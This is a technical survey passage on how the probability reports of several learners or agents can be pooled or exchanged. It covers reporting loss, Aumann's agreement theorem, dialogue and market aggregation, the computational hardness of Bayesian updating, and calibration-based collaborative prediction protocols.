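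A common compromise is extremizing, which means averaging the log-odds and multiplying the average by a number greater than one. In the coin example with different tosses, the right multiplier is about 1.58, between 1 for the geometric pool and 2 for corrected pooling. Neyman cites research in which a multiplier of 2 worked well on real forecasts, whatever the number of forecasters. With many forecasters, 2 is far below the multiplier in corrected pooling, which equals the number of forecasters. Adding more reports helps less when they all come from the same source. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) calculates that if many reports each add independent noise to one shared reading, their combined precision cannot exceed the reading's.

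Tammet and colleagues used simulations to measure how much worse forecasts get under the wrong pooling rule. When two sources had conditionally independent evidence and an even prior, corrected pooling was exact. The linear pool lost 21% of the possible improvement in log loss over always reporting 50%, and the geometric pool lost 17%. When the prior was 30%, multiplying the odds without correcting for the prior lost 16% of the possible improvement over always reporting the prior. When the reports described alternative readings of a question, multiplying the odds did worse than always reporting 50%.

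### When the reports hide the evidence

Sometimes no pooling rule can recover the right answer, because the reports leave out information the receiver needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of a customer who has ordered one of two types of connector. One learner knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely and neither learner's knowledge gives any clue to the other's, each learner always reports a 50% chance that the types match, even though together they know whether they do.

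This is the parity problem, which has the same structure as the two coins in the first section. Two learners each hold one random bit, and the question is whether the bits match. The bits are independent, but not conditionally independent given the answer, because the answer and either bit together determine the other bit. Neyman uses this structure as a standard example of complements, which are signals that are each worth more once the other is known.

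Chu and Shen define reporting loss to measure how much information disappears when learners send exact probabilities instead of evidence. Let Y be the outcome, S the shared information, U all the private evidence, and P* the list of exact reports. The lowest expected log loss that a receiver can achieve with given information is the conditional entropy of Y, written H, which measures the uncertainty that remains on average. Reporting loss is the difference between this value with the reports and with the evidence:

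Δ = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*).

The last expression is the conditional mutual information between the outcome and the evidence given the reports. It measures how much more a receiver could learn about the outcome from the evidence after seeing the reports. The two expressions are equal because anyone with S and U can calculate the reports, so adding P* to the evidence adds no information. Reporting loss is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the pooled posterior and the best forecast from the reports. The definition assumes exact reports, so it captures the limits of the message format and excludes learners' mistakes in calculating probabilities. Chu and Shen use this distinction in their experiments with language models.

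In the parity problem, a receiver with only the reports has a 50% probability and an entropy of log 2, while a receiver with both bits has no uncertainty. The reporting loss is therefore log 2, or about 0.693 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), which is the largest possible for a yes-or-no question.

Information can also disappear when the learners' evidence is conditionally independent given the true hypothesis. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely hypotheses is true, and the question is "Is it hypothesis 1?" A referee tells each learner one false hypothesis, choosing at random and separately for each learner. A learner who hears that hypothesis 2 is false reports one half, because hypotheses 1 and 3 are still equally likely. A learner who hears that hypothesis 3 is false reports one half too. The possible cases are:

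| What the learners hear | Chance of this case | Reports | Pooled posterior for hypothesis 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hears "not 2", the other "not 3" | 1/6 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Both hear "not 2", or both hear "not 3" | 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one hears "not 1" | 1/2 | At least one 0 | 0 |

Two reports of one half can therefore mean either that hypothesis 1 is certain or that its probability is one half. The best forecast from these reports is 2/3, the average of the probabilities in the first two cases, weighted by the chance of each case. Corrected pooling also gives 2/3, since the reported odds are both 1 and the prior odds are 1/2. This forecast is too low in the first case and too high in the second. The reporting loss is about 0.087 nats.

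The problem is that the referee's messages are independent given which hypothesis is true, but not given the answer to the question. Suppose the answer is "no". If one learner hears that hypothesis 2 is false, hypothesis 3 must be true, so the other learner can't hear that 3 is false. The learners can avoid the loss by reporting their probabilities for all three hypotheses. If one reports (1/2, 0, 1/2) and the other reports (1/2, 1/2, 0), multiplying them and rescaling puts all the probability on hypothesis 1.

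In both examples, different observations lead to the same report. If every observation produced a different report, a receiver who knew how the evidence arose could work out what each learner had seen. The reporting loss would be zero even without conditional independence, although corrected pooling could still give the wrong answer. For example, suppose each bit in the parity problem is 1 with probability 0.51. A learner with a 1 reports a 51% chance of a match, and a learner with a 0 reports 49%. A receiver who knows this can infer both bits and answer with certainty. Corrected pooling gives only a 52% chance of a match when both bits are 1 and 48% when both are 0, although the bits match in both cases. If the learners round their reports to the nearest 10%, they always report 50%, and the reporting loss is again almost exactly log 2.

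## Exchanging estimates until they agree

After learners report their probabilities, they can revise them based on each other's reports and report again. A revised report may reveal information that the first did not, because it depends on the other learners' reports as well as the learner's own evidence. If the learners share a prior and reason without error, they always end up agreeing, but the probability they agree on can be far from the pooled posterior.

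### Aumann's theorem

The standard model starts from a finite list of states, exactly one of which is true. A learner's information partition divides these states into cells. The learner observes which cell contains the true state, but not which state in that cell is true.

Liang gives an example with four equally likely states, in which the event of interest is that the state is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and Ben learns only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}. If the true state is 2, Ann's probability for the event is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, because it is the same in every state they consider possible. So two rational learners with a common prior can know each other's estimates and still disagree.

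They cannot disagree if their estimates are common knowledge, which means that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. In the example, the second condition fails because Ben doesn't know that Ann knows his estimate. He thinks the state might be 3, and in state 3 Ann would think it might be 4, where Ben would be certain of the event.

We can find what is common knowledge by starting from the true state and repeatedly adding every state that shares a cell, in either partition, with a state already in the set. We call the set M once it stops growing. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state in M. In the example, M contains all four states, and Ben's estimate differs among them, so his estimate is not common knowledge.

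Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two learners have a common prior, and their posteriors for an event A are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. The proof takes a few lines. M is made up of whole cells of the first learner's partition. Because that learner's posterior is common knowledge, it has the same value q₁ in each of those cells, so P(A and C) = q₁ × P(C) for every cell C in M. Adding up over the cells gives P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M), and therefore

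q₁ = P(A | M).

The same steps for the second learner give q₂ = P(A | M), so q₁ = q₂.

The proof uses the common prior in its last step, where the same P appears in both results. Learners with different priors would each arrive at their own P(A | M), and these can differ. The proof also shows that the learners agree on the probability an outsider would give if the outsider knew only what was common knowledge. The two learners together may know much more than that.

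### How a dialogue reaches agreement

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) shows how learners can reach common knowledge by talking. One learner announces its probability for the event. The other discards every state in which the speaker would have announced something different, updates, and announces its own probability. They continue taking turns in this way.

The dialogue ends because the learners have only finitely many cells to rule out. An announcement is informative only if it rules out at least one of the speaker's cells, so learners who start with n₁ and n₂ cells can make at most (n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) informative announcements. Once each learner in turn has made an announcement that rules out nothing, no later announcement can rule anything out. Their estimates are then common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem.

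A learner can convey information by repeating itself. Liang gives a dialogue with nine equally likely states. Suppose these are nine parts of a machine, one of which is broken, and the warranty covers only parts 3 and 4. Bob's test tells him whether the broken part is among 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Carly's tells her whether it is among 1–4, among 5–8, or part 9. In fact part 1 is broken. In each round, both announce their probability that the warranty covers the repair:

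| Round | Bob | Carly | Newly ruled out in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Parts 5 to 9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Part 4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Nothing |

Neither learns anything from the first round, since Carly already knew that the broken part was among 1–4 and Bob that it was among 1–3. If Bob's test had pointed to parts 4–6, he would have learned from Carly's 1/2 that part 4 was broken, and he would have moved to certainty. When he repeats 1/3 instead, Carly can rule out part 4, so she also moves to 1/3, which is the pooled posterior.

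Such standoffs can last for any number of rounds. Matching estimates also don't prove that a dialogue is over, because learners can announce the same number several times and then change it. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a case in which two learners both say 1/4, twice each, and then both say 3/4. Each 1/4 after the first rules out cases in which the speaker would have been certain by then.

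They also prove that almost any finite sequence of announcements could come from two rational learners with a common prior. The only restriction is that when one learner announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. Someone who sees only the transcript, and not the learners' partitions, cannot tell whether the learners are reasoning well.

Learners also reach agreement in larger groups where each hears only its neighbours, as long as messages can travel from any learner to any other. Mossel and Tamuz show this by supposing that two neighbours who hear each other settle on different estimates. The average of the two would have a lower expected squared error than the worse one. But the learner with the worse estimate knows both numbers and could have used the average, so its estimate was not the best it could make.

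### Agreement without the pooled answer

None of these arguments guarantees that the final estimate is the pooled posterior. Liang gives a counterexample with four equally likely states, where the event is that the state is 1 or 4. One learner observes whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and the other observes whether it is in {1,3} or {2,4}. Each of these sets contains one state in which the event is true and one in which it is false, so both learners always estimate its probability as one half, and exchanging estimates never changes this. If the true state is 1 and they share their observations instead, they learn that the state is in both {1,2} and {1,3}, so it must be 1 and the event is certain. This is the parity problem again, with the row and column of a two-by-two table as the two bits.

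Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) describe such cases as rare. They prove that, with probability 1, the dialogue takes the learners to the pooled posterior in one step. The reason is easiest to see when the prior probabilities of the states are drawn at random from a continuous range. Two of a learner's cells then almost never give exactly the same posterior, unless it is 0 or 1, which settles the question anyway. The first announcement therefore identifies the speaker's cell, and the listener can combine it with its own.

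This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the announced probability encodes the evidence. A learner that has taken 20 yes-or-no readings could have seen any of more than a million sequences. If each sequence leads to a different posterior, neighbouring posteriors are on average less than a millionth apart. The speaker has to announce its probability to that precision, and the listener has to know the prior just as precisely to decode it.

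Real questions also aren't drawn at random. People often ask whether two things match, such as whether a part fits a socket or whether two records describe the same person, and seeing only one of the two may not make either answer more likely.

The result also depends on exact agreement. Suppose the four states have probabilities of 26%, 24%, 25% and 25%. The first learner announces 52% or 50%, which reveals its cell, so both learners become certain if they continue the dialogue to the end. But before either has spoken, their estimates are only about one percentage point apart. Learners who consider this close enough will stop there, although the pooled posterior is 0 or 1. A useful guarantee therefore has to cover learners who nearly agree, which requires the evidence to have some structure.

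### Conditionally independent evidence

Mossel and Tamuz prove that if the truth has two possible values and the learners' evidence is conditionally independent given the truth, learners who agree on a probability hold the pooled posterior. It doesn't matter how they came to agree, as long as each still knows its own evidence and everything they know derives from the group's evidence.

For the proof, let Zᵢ be learner i's evidence increment and Z the sum of all the increments. Under conditional independence, the pooled posterior depends only on Z and increases with it, so we can write it as f(Z). Consider all the cases in which the learners agree on a particular number b.

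1. Learner i knows Zᵢ and still estimates b. So the average of f(Z) is b whatever value Zᵢ takes, which means that Zᵢ and f(Z) are uncorrelated.
2. Since this is true of every learner, the sum Z is also uncorrelated with f(Z).
3. But f(Z) rises with Z, and a varying quantity always has a positive correlation with an increasing function of itself. So Z cannot vary. It has the same value in all these cases, and b equals f(Z).

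In the four-state example, the proof fails at the outset because the pooled posterior is not a function of a sum of separate increments.

The restriction to two possible truths also matters, because conditional independence is not enough when there are three. In the previous section's referee example, a learner who hears "not 2" and another who hears "not 3" both settle on a probability of two thirds for hypothesis 1, although their combined information shows that it is true.

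Learners can avoid this by communicating about the whole unknown quantity rather than one event. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (Deshpande, Mossel and Sohn, 2023) studies learners who repeatedly send their neighbours a random draw from their current posterior. If the initial evidence is conditionally independent and meets mild technical conditions, every learner in a connected network converges to the pooled posterior.

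This requires the learners to interpret the messages correctly. In a variant, two learners estimate the bias of a coin, and each mistakes the other's messages for fresh tosses. They still end up agreeing, but they become completely certain of a value that depends on chance. The probability that this value equals the mean of the pooled posterior is zero. Deshpande and colleagues suggest the variant as an abstract model of two language models that treat each other's answers as new sources.

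Learners may also share a source without knowing it, which breaks conditional independence. Suppose two independent test reports on a machine are each right 70% of the time, and the prior probability of a fault is 50%. Two inspectors each pick one report at random, and neither knows which one the other read. If both inspectors read that there is a fault, each first estimates its probability at 70%, moves to 75% after hearing the other's estimate, and stops there. The pooled posterior is 70% if they read the same report and 84% if they read different ones.

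*From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* proves a weaker result under a weaker condition, that the evidence increments of n learners are uncorrelated given the truth. If the learners agree on a probability, the verdict it favours is wrong with probability at most 4D/(n + D), where D measures how noisy each learner's evidence is. For sensors that are right 70% of the time, with even prior odds, D is 5.25, so the bound is 20% for 100 learners and 2% for 1,000. If the 100 sensors were conditionally independent, the pooled verdict would be wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. Even when the bound is small, the learners may be ignoring evidence that would have made them certain. For example, each learner could also hold one of n bits whose parity determines the truth, and never share it.

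### Substitutes and near agreement

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, replace independence with a condition on how much each signal is worth. At any point in a conversation between Alice and Bob, the messages so far leave a set of signals that Alice might have and a set that Bob might have. Together these form a rectangle, like a block of rows and columns in a table. Within a rectangle, let err(·) be the lowest expected squared error that somebody could achieve with the signals in brackets, given that the true pair of signals lies in the rectangle. The signals are rectangle substitutes if, in every possible rectangle,

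err(Bob's) − err(both) ≤ err(neither) − err(Alice's).

Alice's signal must never be worth more to someone who already has Bob's (the left side) than to someone who has neither (the right side).

Parity violates the condition by a wide margin. The best estimate given at most one bit is one half, with an expected squared error of 1/4. Given both bits, the error is zero. Alice's bit therefore reduces the expected squared error, by 1/4, only for someone who already has Bob's.

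Under rectangle substitutes, estimates that nearly agree are also nearly accurate. If a and b are the two final estimates and the average of (a − b)²/4 is at most ε, then each estimate has an expected squared distance of at most 10ε^(1/3) from the pooled estimate. To prove this, Frongillo and colleagues divide the scale from 0 to 1 into short intervals. Because the estimates nearly agree, Bob can usually guess which interval contains Alice's, so learning the interval would barely change his estimate. Somebody who knew only the interval would gain little from the rest of Alice's signal, since it can move her estimate only within that interval. By the substitutes condition, Bob would gain no more from it than that person would.

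The cube root makes the guarantee weak in practice. If the estimates typically differ by one percentage point, the bound on their squared distance from the pooled estimate is 0.29, but always estimating one half gives a squared distance of at most 0.25. To guarantee a typical distance of ten points from the pooled estimate, the learners would have to agree to within about 0.006 of a point. These are worst-case figures, and actual errors may be much smaller. The theorem also limits how much the estimates can change later. If the learners nearly agree on average over all cases, their estimates will stay fairly close to their current values, so they cannot remain at 1/4 for a long time and then jump to 3/4.

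Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is strong, since it must hold in every rectangle. If the inequality fails by at most δ on average, the bound grows by only δ. But ordinary evidence can violate the condition. For example, two conditionally independent sensors that are each right 70% of the time are substitutes if the prior probability of a fault is 20%, because the first reading lowers the expected squared error by 0.0174 and the second by 0.0167. If the prior is 1%, they are not substitutes, because the first reading lowers the error by 0.000074 and the second by 0.000125. One alarm raises the probability of a fault from 1% to only 2.3%, while two raise it to 5.2%, and squared error gives more weight to the larger change. Exact agreement still yields the pooled posterior here, by Mossel and Tamuz's theorem, so rectangle substitutes are sufficient but not necessary.

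Log loss avoids this difficulty. Kong and Schoenebeck measure the value of a learner's evidence by the mutual information between that evidence and the outcome, given everything said so far. This equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's belief and the belief of an outsider who has heard only the conversation. They prove that if the learners' evidence is conditionally independent given the outcome, and each of n learners has at most ε left to contribute, then all of them together have at most nε.

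For two learners, the proof splits the value of their combined evidence into the value of the first learner's evidence and the extra value of the second's once the first's is known. Under conditional independence, this extra value is no greater than the value of the second learner's evidence alone. Each part is therefore at most ε, and the total is at most 2ε.

This bound is far tighter than the one with the cube root. If two learners' beliefs are near one half and typically one percentage point from the outsider's, then ε is about 0.0002, and the outsider's estimate is typically within about 1.4 points of the pooled posterior. Kong and Schoenebeck also need conditional independence only when the learners have similar beliefs. But a shared source or a question about whether two things match can violate their condition, as it violates Mossel and Tamuz's.

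### Market prices

In a market, traders may have reasons to hide what they know. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, asks when the price of a security still reaches its expected value given all the traders' information. In one of his models, which is close to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's dialogue, traders take turns revising a public forecast, and each is paid the amount by which their revision improves the forecast's score. Traders who care only about their next payment announce their true estimates, as in the dialogue, but those who look further ahead might mislead the others now and profit by correcting them later.

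If the security is separable, the price converges to the pooled estimate in every equilibrium. For any other security, there is some common prior and some equilibrium in which it does not. Roughly, a security is separable if, under any beliefs about the states that leave its value uncertain, at least one trader might receive a signal that would shift the estimate. A security that pays out if two traders' bits match is not separable, because when the bits are fair, neither trader's bit shifts the estimate.

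Securities whose value is the sum of the traders' signals are separable, for much the same reason that Mossel and Tamuz's theorem holds. If no trader's signal shifted the estimate, the value would be uncorrelated with every signal, and so with their sum. But the sum is the value, and only a constant is uncorrelated with itself. Ostrovsky's result also covers increasing functions of a sum, including the pooled posterior of conditionally independent learners. A security that pays out in exactly one state is separable too.

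So separability allows some evidence that the other conditions exclude. Suppose a tank leaks only if two valves have both failed, each valve is as likely as not to have failed, and each learner inspects one. Their observations are complements: one inspection lowers the expected squared error by 0.0625, and the other then lowers it by 0.125. Yet a learner with a sound valve says 0 and one with a failed valve says one half, so their reports reveal everything. The conditions apply to the examples as follows:

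| Example | Conditionally independent given the answer | Substitutes under squared error | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors, prior 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two sensors, prior 1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Leak if both valves fail | No | No | Yes |
| Two bits match | No | No | No |

Ostrovsky's theorem concerns the limit as trading continues, and gives no bound for prices that have merely stopped moving much. A small change in the traders' private information can also destroy separability, as Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*. They therefore let traders buy more signals in every period, and find that nearly all securities aggregate information once signals are cheap enough, whatever the traders knew at the start.

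The theorem also assumes that each trader assigns a single precise probability to every state. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) consider traders who have imprecise beliefs and dislike that imprecision. With such traders, separable securities may no longer aggregate information, and an uninformed market maker's opening price can affect how much information the final price reflects. Their experiment with prediction markets confirmed both effects.

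## Agreement among learners with limited computation and no shared prior

A dialogue between two rational learners always ends in agreement, but the proof in the previous section only caps the number of messages at the number of things the learners might have observed, which is about two million if each has 20 yes-or-no readings. The proof also assumes that the learners share a prior and update on every message without error. Later work has shown that the dialogue can be much shorter, that exact updating can be infeasible, and that learners can do without a prior if they aim for a more modest target than the pooled posterior.

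### How many messages agreement takes

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), considers two learners with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. He proves that they need at most

1/(δε²)

messages before their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To come within ten percentage points with 90% probability, they need at most 1,000 messages, whether each of them holds ten readings or ten million.

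The proof uses expected squared error. Suppose Alice announces a and Bob then updates his estimate to b. Bob now knows her estimate as well as his own evidence, so his estimates average to a over all the cases in which she would announce a. His expected squared error is therefore lower than hers by exactly the average of (b − a)². If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, this average is more than δε². Each message that leaves the estimates this far apart this often therefore reduces the expected squared error by more than δε², and the error cannot fall below zero. Aaronson's count assumes the error can fall by as much as 1 in total. But always guessing one half gives a squared error of at most 1/4, so the same argument gives a limit of 250 messages in the example.

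The proof also implies that in a rational argument, if Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies that it is 90%, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. This is odd because people rarely expect that when they argue.

The messages can be very short. The learners use an imaginary onlooker, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no evidence of his own. Both learners can calculate Charlie's estimate. The speaker says "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

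In the factory example, the machine has a 20% prior probability of being faulty. If ε is 20 percentage points, the threshold is five points. After an alarm, Alice puts the probability of a fault at 37% and says "high". After a quiet reading, she puts it at 10% and says "low". Either word reveals her reading, which a verdict of "faulty" or "sound" would not. If she says "high", Charlie moves his estimate to 37%. If Bob's sensor has also raised an alarm, his estimate is now 58%, and he says "high" too.

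To see why this always works, suppose Alice and Bob differ by more than ε. Then at least one of them is more than ε/2 from Charlie. If it is the speaker, she says "high" or "low", and Charlie moves by more than ε/4. If it is the listener, either his reply moves Charlie, or the speaker's message has already moved one of them much of the way. In each case someone's expected squared error falls by a fixed fraction of δε². Aaronson gets a limit of 3,072/(δε²) messages and says he did not try to make the constant small.

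He also constructs cases in which announcing exact estimates takes almost 1/ε² messages. In these cases, each bit that one learner reveals makes another of the listener's bits relevant, so a new gap opens as soon as the old one closes. The learners can avoid this if each sends its bits in a single batch, with slightly more random noise on each successive bit, so that the remaining gap is small. For N learners on a network where a message can travel between any two of them in at most d steps, the limit on messages is of order Nd²/(δε²).

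All these limits concern only agreement, and learners can agree without knowing the answer, as in the parity problem. The probability 1 − δ also comes from the learners' own prior. If that prior is wrong, most cases that actually occur may be ones the learners considered negligible, and the limit does not apply to those cases.

Even a short exchange of messages can require a lot of computation. To interpret Bob's third message, Alice has to consider everything he might have observed that fits his first two. Aaronson shows that learners can approximate this by sampling, if they can draw random cases consistent with either learner's evidence. A small sampling error could turn a "medium" into a "high", so the learners add noise to their messages to blur the thresholds. Someone who knew all the evidence and read the transcript could then hardly distinguish them from perfect Bayesians. The number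 of samples does not depend on how much evidence the learners have, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). When ε and δ are both 0.1, that expression is a billion, and Aaronson concedes that the procedure is impractical.

### Exact updating in a network

*Bayesian Decision Making in Groups Is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies the problem of computing what a learner in a network should announce next, given its own private signal and everything it has heard. Each learner receives one signal, and the signals are conditionally independent given the truth. In every round, the learners announce either their best guess or their exact probability to those who can hear them. Everyone knows the network and the reliability of every signal.

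The opening rounds are easy, because the neighbours' first announcements reveal their signals and the listener adds up the evidence increments. Later announcements are harder to interpret because they combine evidence from learners whom the listener cannot hear. Suppose an observer with no sensor hears from two colleagues, one of whom has combined the readings of sensors 1 and 2, and the other those of sensors 2 and 3. Both announce a 20% probability of a fault, so in each pair one sensor sounded and the other was quiet. Either sensors 1 and 3 sounded and sensor 2 was quiet, or only sensor 2 sounded. All three readings together would put the probability of a fault at 37% in the first case and 10% in the second. The observer can't tell which case holds, so it averages the two figures, weighted by how likely each case is, and stays at 20%.

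There are only two patterns to weigh here, but the number can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Hązła and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of well-known search problems for which no fast method is known.

For learners who announce best guesses, the proof builds a network around one of these problems, called vertex cover. In a set of points joined by links, a cover is a group of points that includes at least one end of every link, and the task is to find the smallest cover. Hązła and colleagues assign a learner to each point and another to each link. A link's learner hears the two at its ends and announces 1 if and only if at least one of them received a positive signal. An observer who hears 1 from every link's learner knows that the points with positive signals form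 a cover. If a cover with 85% of the points exists, the observer should be almost certain of one answer, and if every cover needs 99.9% of them, it should be almost certain of the other. Distinguishing these cases is NP-hard, so the observer cannot in general quickly compute even a rough approximation of the belief it should hold.

This result is about the worst case. The signal patterns in the proof have an exponentially small probability, and Hązła and colleagues do not claim that such networks are common. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) proves that the worst case is even harder than they first showed. When learners share their best guesses, the problem is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. When they share exact probabilities, it is at least as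 hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

Several kinds of network make the calculation easy:

- In a transitive network, each learner directly hears everyone who influences it, even indirectly. It can then consider each neighbour's possible signals separately, and the work grows only with the square of the number of learners.
- In a rooted tree, evidence reaches each learner by a single path. If the learners announce probabilities, a listener can add up the changes in its neighbours' log-odds, much as the channel filter does. A direct link from sensor 2 to the observer would solve the three-sensor example in a similar way.
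- If only a fixed number of others can influence any learner, the work stays manageable however large the network becomes.

The form of the evidence also affects how hard the computation is. According to the 2018 paper, an efficient method exists for any network when the signals are normally distributed and the learners announce their beliefs.

### Calibration in place of a prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires neither a shared prior nor exact updates. Its main example is a doctor and a predictive model, and nobody could write down a prior that covers the information both have. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch.

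Instead, each party has to be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens on 30% of the days when it predicts 30%, and likewise for every other prediction. Collina and colleagues require that on the days when one party predicts v′ and the other replies v, the average outcome is v. A Bayesian with a correct prior passes this test because its estimates are unbiased given the whole conversation, but the test only requires them to be unbiased given the last two predictions. If the parties round to the nearest ten percentage points, there are 121 pairs to check in each round, whereas a ten-round conversation can take almost 26 billion forms.

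Calibration is enough to make Aaronson's argument work. Suppose that on 100 days the doctor says 40% and the model replies 60%, and that 60 of the patients turn out to be ill. The doctor's average squared error on those days is 0.28 and the model's is 0.24. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point gap between their predictions. So each round in which the parties are more than ε apart on a fraction δ of days lowers the average error by at least δε². Given enough days, the parties come within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days.

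This holds for any sequence of patients, even one chosen by an adversary. An existing model can take part without retraining, because an algorithm can keep the model's first prediction and correct its later ones for past bias. The doctor doesn't have to state numbers either. If both parties name only the treatment they consider best, then within at most 1/(δε) rounds each will judge the other's choice to be within ε of its own.

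### Competing with the best joint model

Calibrated parties can agree on a poor answer, just as Bayesians can. *Collaborative Prediction* gives conditions under which they also match a learner that sees both parties' data. That learner is the best model in some class H_J, such as all linear models on the combined data. This is a weaker standard than the pooled posterior, but it can be defined without a prior.

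Each day Alice and Bob see different features of the same case, exchange predictions for K rounds, and then learn the outcome y. Alice has a class of models H_A that use only her features, and Bob has a class H_B that use only his. A forecaster has no regret against a class if its total squared error is no higher than that of the best single model in the class, judged in hindsight. It has no swap regret if this is also true on every group of days on which it made the same prediction. In symbols, for every prediction v and every model h in the class,

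Σ (v − yₜ)² ≤ Σ (h(xₜ) − yₜ)²,

where both sums run over the days t on which it predicted v, and xₜ stands for that day's features. Without this stricter condition, a forecaster could make up for ignoring a clue on some days by doing very well on others.

The other ingredient is a weak-learning condition, which links the three classes. Let err(H) be the lowest expected squared error of any model in H, and err(constant) that of the best fixed prediction. The condition is that, for every distribution of cases and every γ > 0,

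if err(constant) − err(H_J) ≥ γ,

then err(constant) − err(H_A) ≥ w(γ) or err(constant) − err(H_B) ≥ w(γ),

where w is a strictly increasing function, so w(γ) is above zero. In words, if the two parties' features together help at all, then at least one party's features must help a little on their own.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. In each of their own rounds, Alice and Bob predict with no swap regret against their own class, separately for each range of the other's last prediction. Standard learning algorithms can achieve this, up to an error per day that shrinks towards zero.
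2. The classes include all constants, so both parties are calibrated in the sense above. In at least one round, their predictions therefore nearly coincide on most days.
3. In that round, a single set of predictions has almost no swap regret against either class.
4. Suppose some joint model still did clearly better. It would have to do better on some group of days with the same prediction v. Since v is close to the average outcome on those days, the joint model would beat the best constant there. By the weak-learning condition, so would one of Alice's models or one of Bob's, which contradicts step 3.
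5. Later rounds do not noticeably increase the error, so the final predictions are about as good as the best joint model.

The parties use experience in place of a shared prior. They need many days, must see the outcome each day, and must both follow the protocol honestly.

Parity violates the weak-learning condition if H_J contains the rule that checks whether the two bits match, because that rule removes all the error and neither bit alone removes any.

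Linear models with bounded outputs satisfy the condition. A joint linear model is the sum of a part that uses Alice's features, a part that uses Bob's and a constant. If its squared error is γ lower than the best constant's, its covariance with the outcome is at least γ/2. This covariance is the sum of the two parts' covariances with the outcome, so one part contributes at least γ/4. Using that part alone, multiplied by a factor α, reduces the squared error by at least αγ/2 − α²C², where C is the largest output the part can have. With α = γ/(4C²), the reduction is γ²/(16C²), which is the required w(γ). The same proof works for other bounded models that split into such a sum and that the parties can scale down.

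### Which parts are necessary

*Collaborative Prediction* also proves that these ingredients are hard to do without, and a simplified version of its constructions illustrates several of the results. Alice sees a fair coin a, which is 0 or 1. The outcome y is another fair coin, and Bob sees the sum a + y. Together they can compute y exactly with a linear model that subtracts a from the sum. Alone, Alice can only predict 1/2, with an expected squared error of 1/4, and Bob's best prediction is half of his sum, with an expected squared error of 1/8.

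The parties have to talk back and forth. Alice's opening prediction is always one half, so no formula that combines the two opening predictions can improve on Bob's. But when Bob predicts one half, Alice knows the sum is 1, and she can answer 1 − a, which is always right.

Ordinary regret would be too weak a requirement. If both parties settled on Bob's predictions, no model in either party's own class would have a lower total error, even though the joint model has zero error. The swap condition rules out this outcome because Alice's model 1 − a has zero error on the days when the prediction is one half.

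The example also does not satisfy the rectangle-substitutes condition of the previous section. Alice's coin does not reduce the error on its own, but it reduces the error by 1/8 for someone who knows Bob's sum. Weak learning allows this because Bob's sum is useful by itself.

If the classes do not satisfy weak learning, there is some distribution on which both parties can agree on a constant prediction and have no swap regret, even though a joint model does better. Linear models need the limit on their outputs. Suppose Alice sees only noise, and Bob sees the same noise plus a signal one tenth as large. Bob's best linear model removes less than 1% of the squared error, but a joint model with large enough weights cancels the noise and removes all of it. Weaker signals make Bob's reduction arbitrarily small, so no fixed function w would work.

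### What Bayesians gain

A Bayesian's estimate is the best possible given everything it knows, so no model that uses only the Bayesian's own features can be expected to beat it on any group of cases. Bayesians with a correct common prior therefore meet the swap-regret requirement automatically. To apply the theorem to a single conversation, *Collaborative Prediction* uses a hypothetical endless series of independent cases drawn from the prior. The average error over the series equals the expected error in any one case.

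Therefore, whatever the prior, two Bayesians who talk for long enough predict at least as well, on average, as the best bounded linear model of their combined features. Earlier results on agreement and accuracy needed assumptions about the prior, such as conditional independence or substitutes. But the bound on any remaining gap shrinks slowly, in proportion to K^(−1/6) for K rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds.

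The value of the guarantee depends on how well linear models predict in the problem at hand. With two sensors on the factory machine, the expected squared error is 0.160 for the prior alone, 0.129 for the best linear model and 0.126 for the pooled posterior. Matching the linear model achieves 92% of the possible improvement over the prior alone. In the parity problem, the best linear model always predicts one half, and the learners match it without communicating.

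## Passing predictions along a chain or network

In the previous section, two parties respond to each other many times about the same case. Often, however, predictions travel only one way. A learner fits its model once, passes on its predictions and gets no response from later learners. Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, ask when a learner late in such a network predicts as well as one with all the data.

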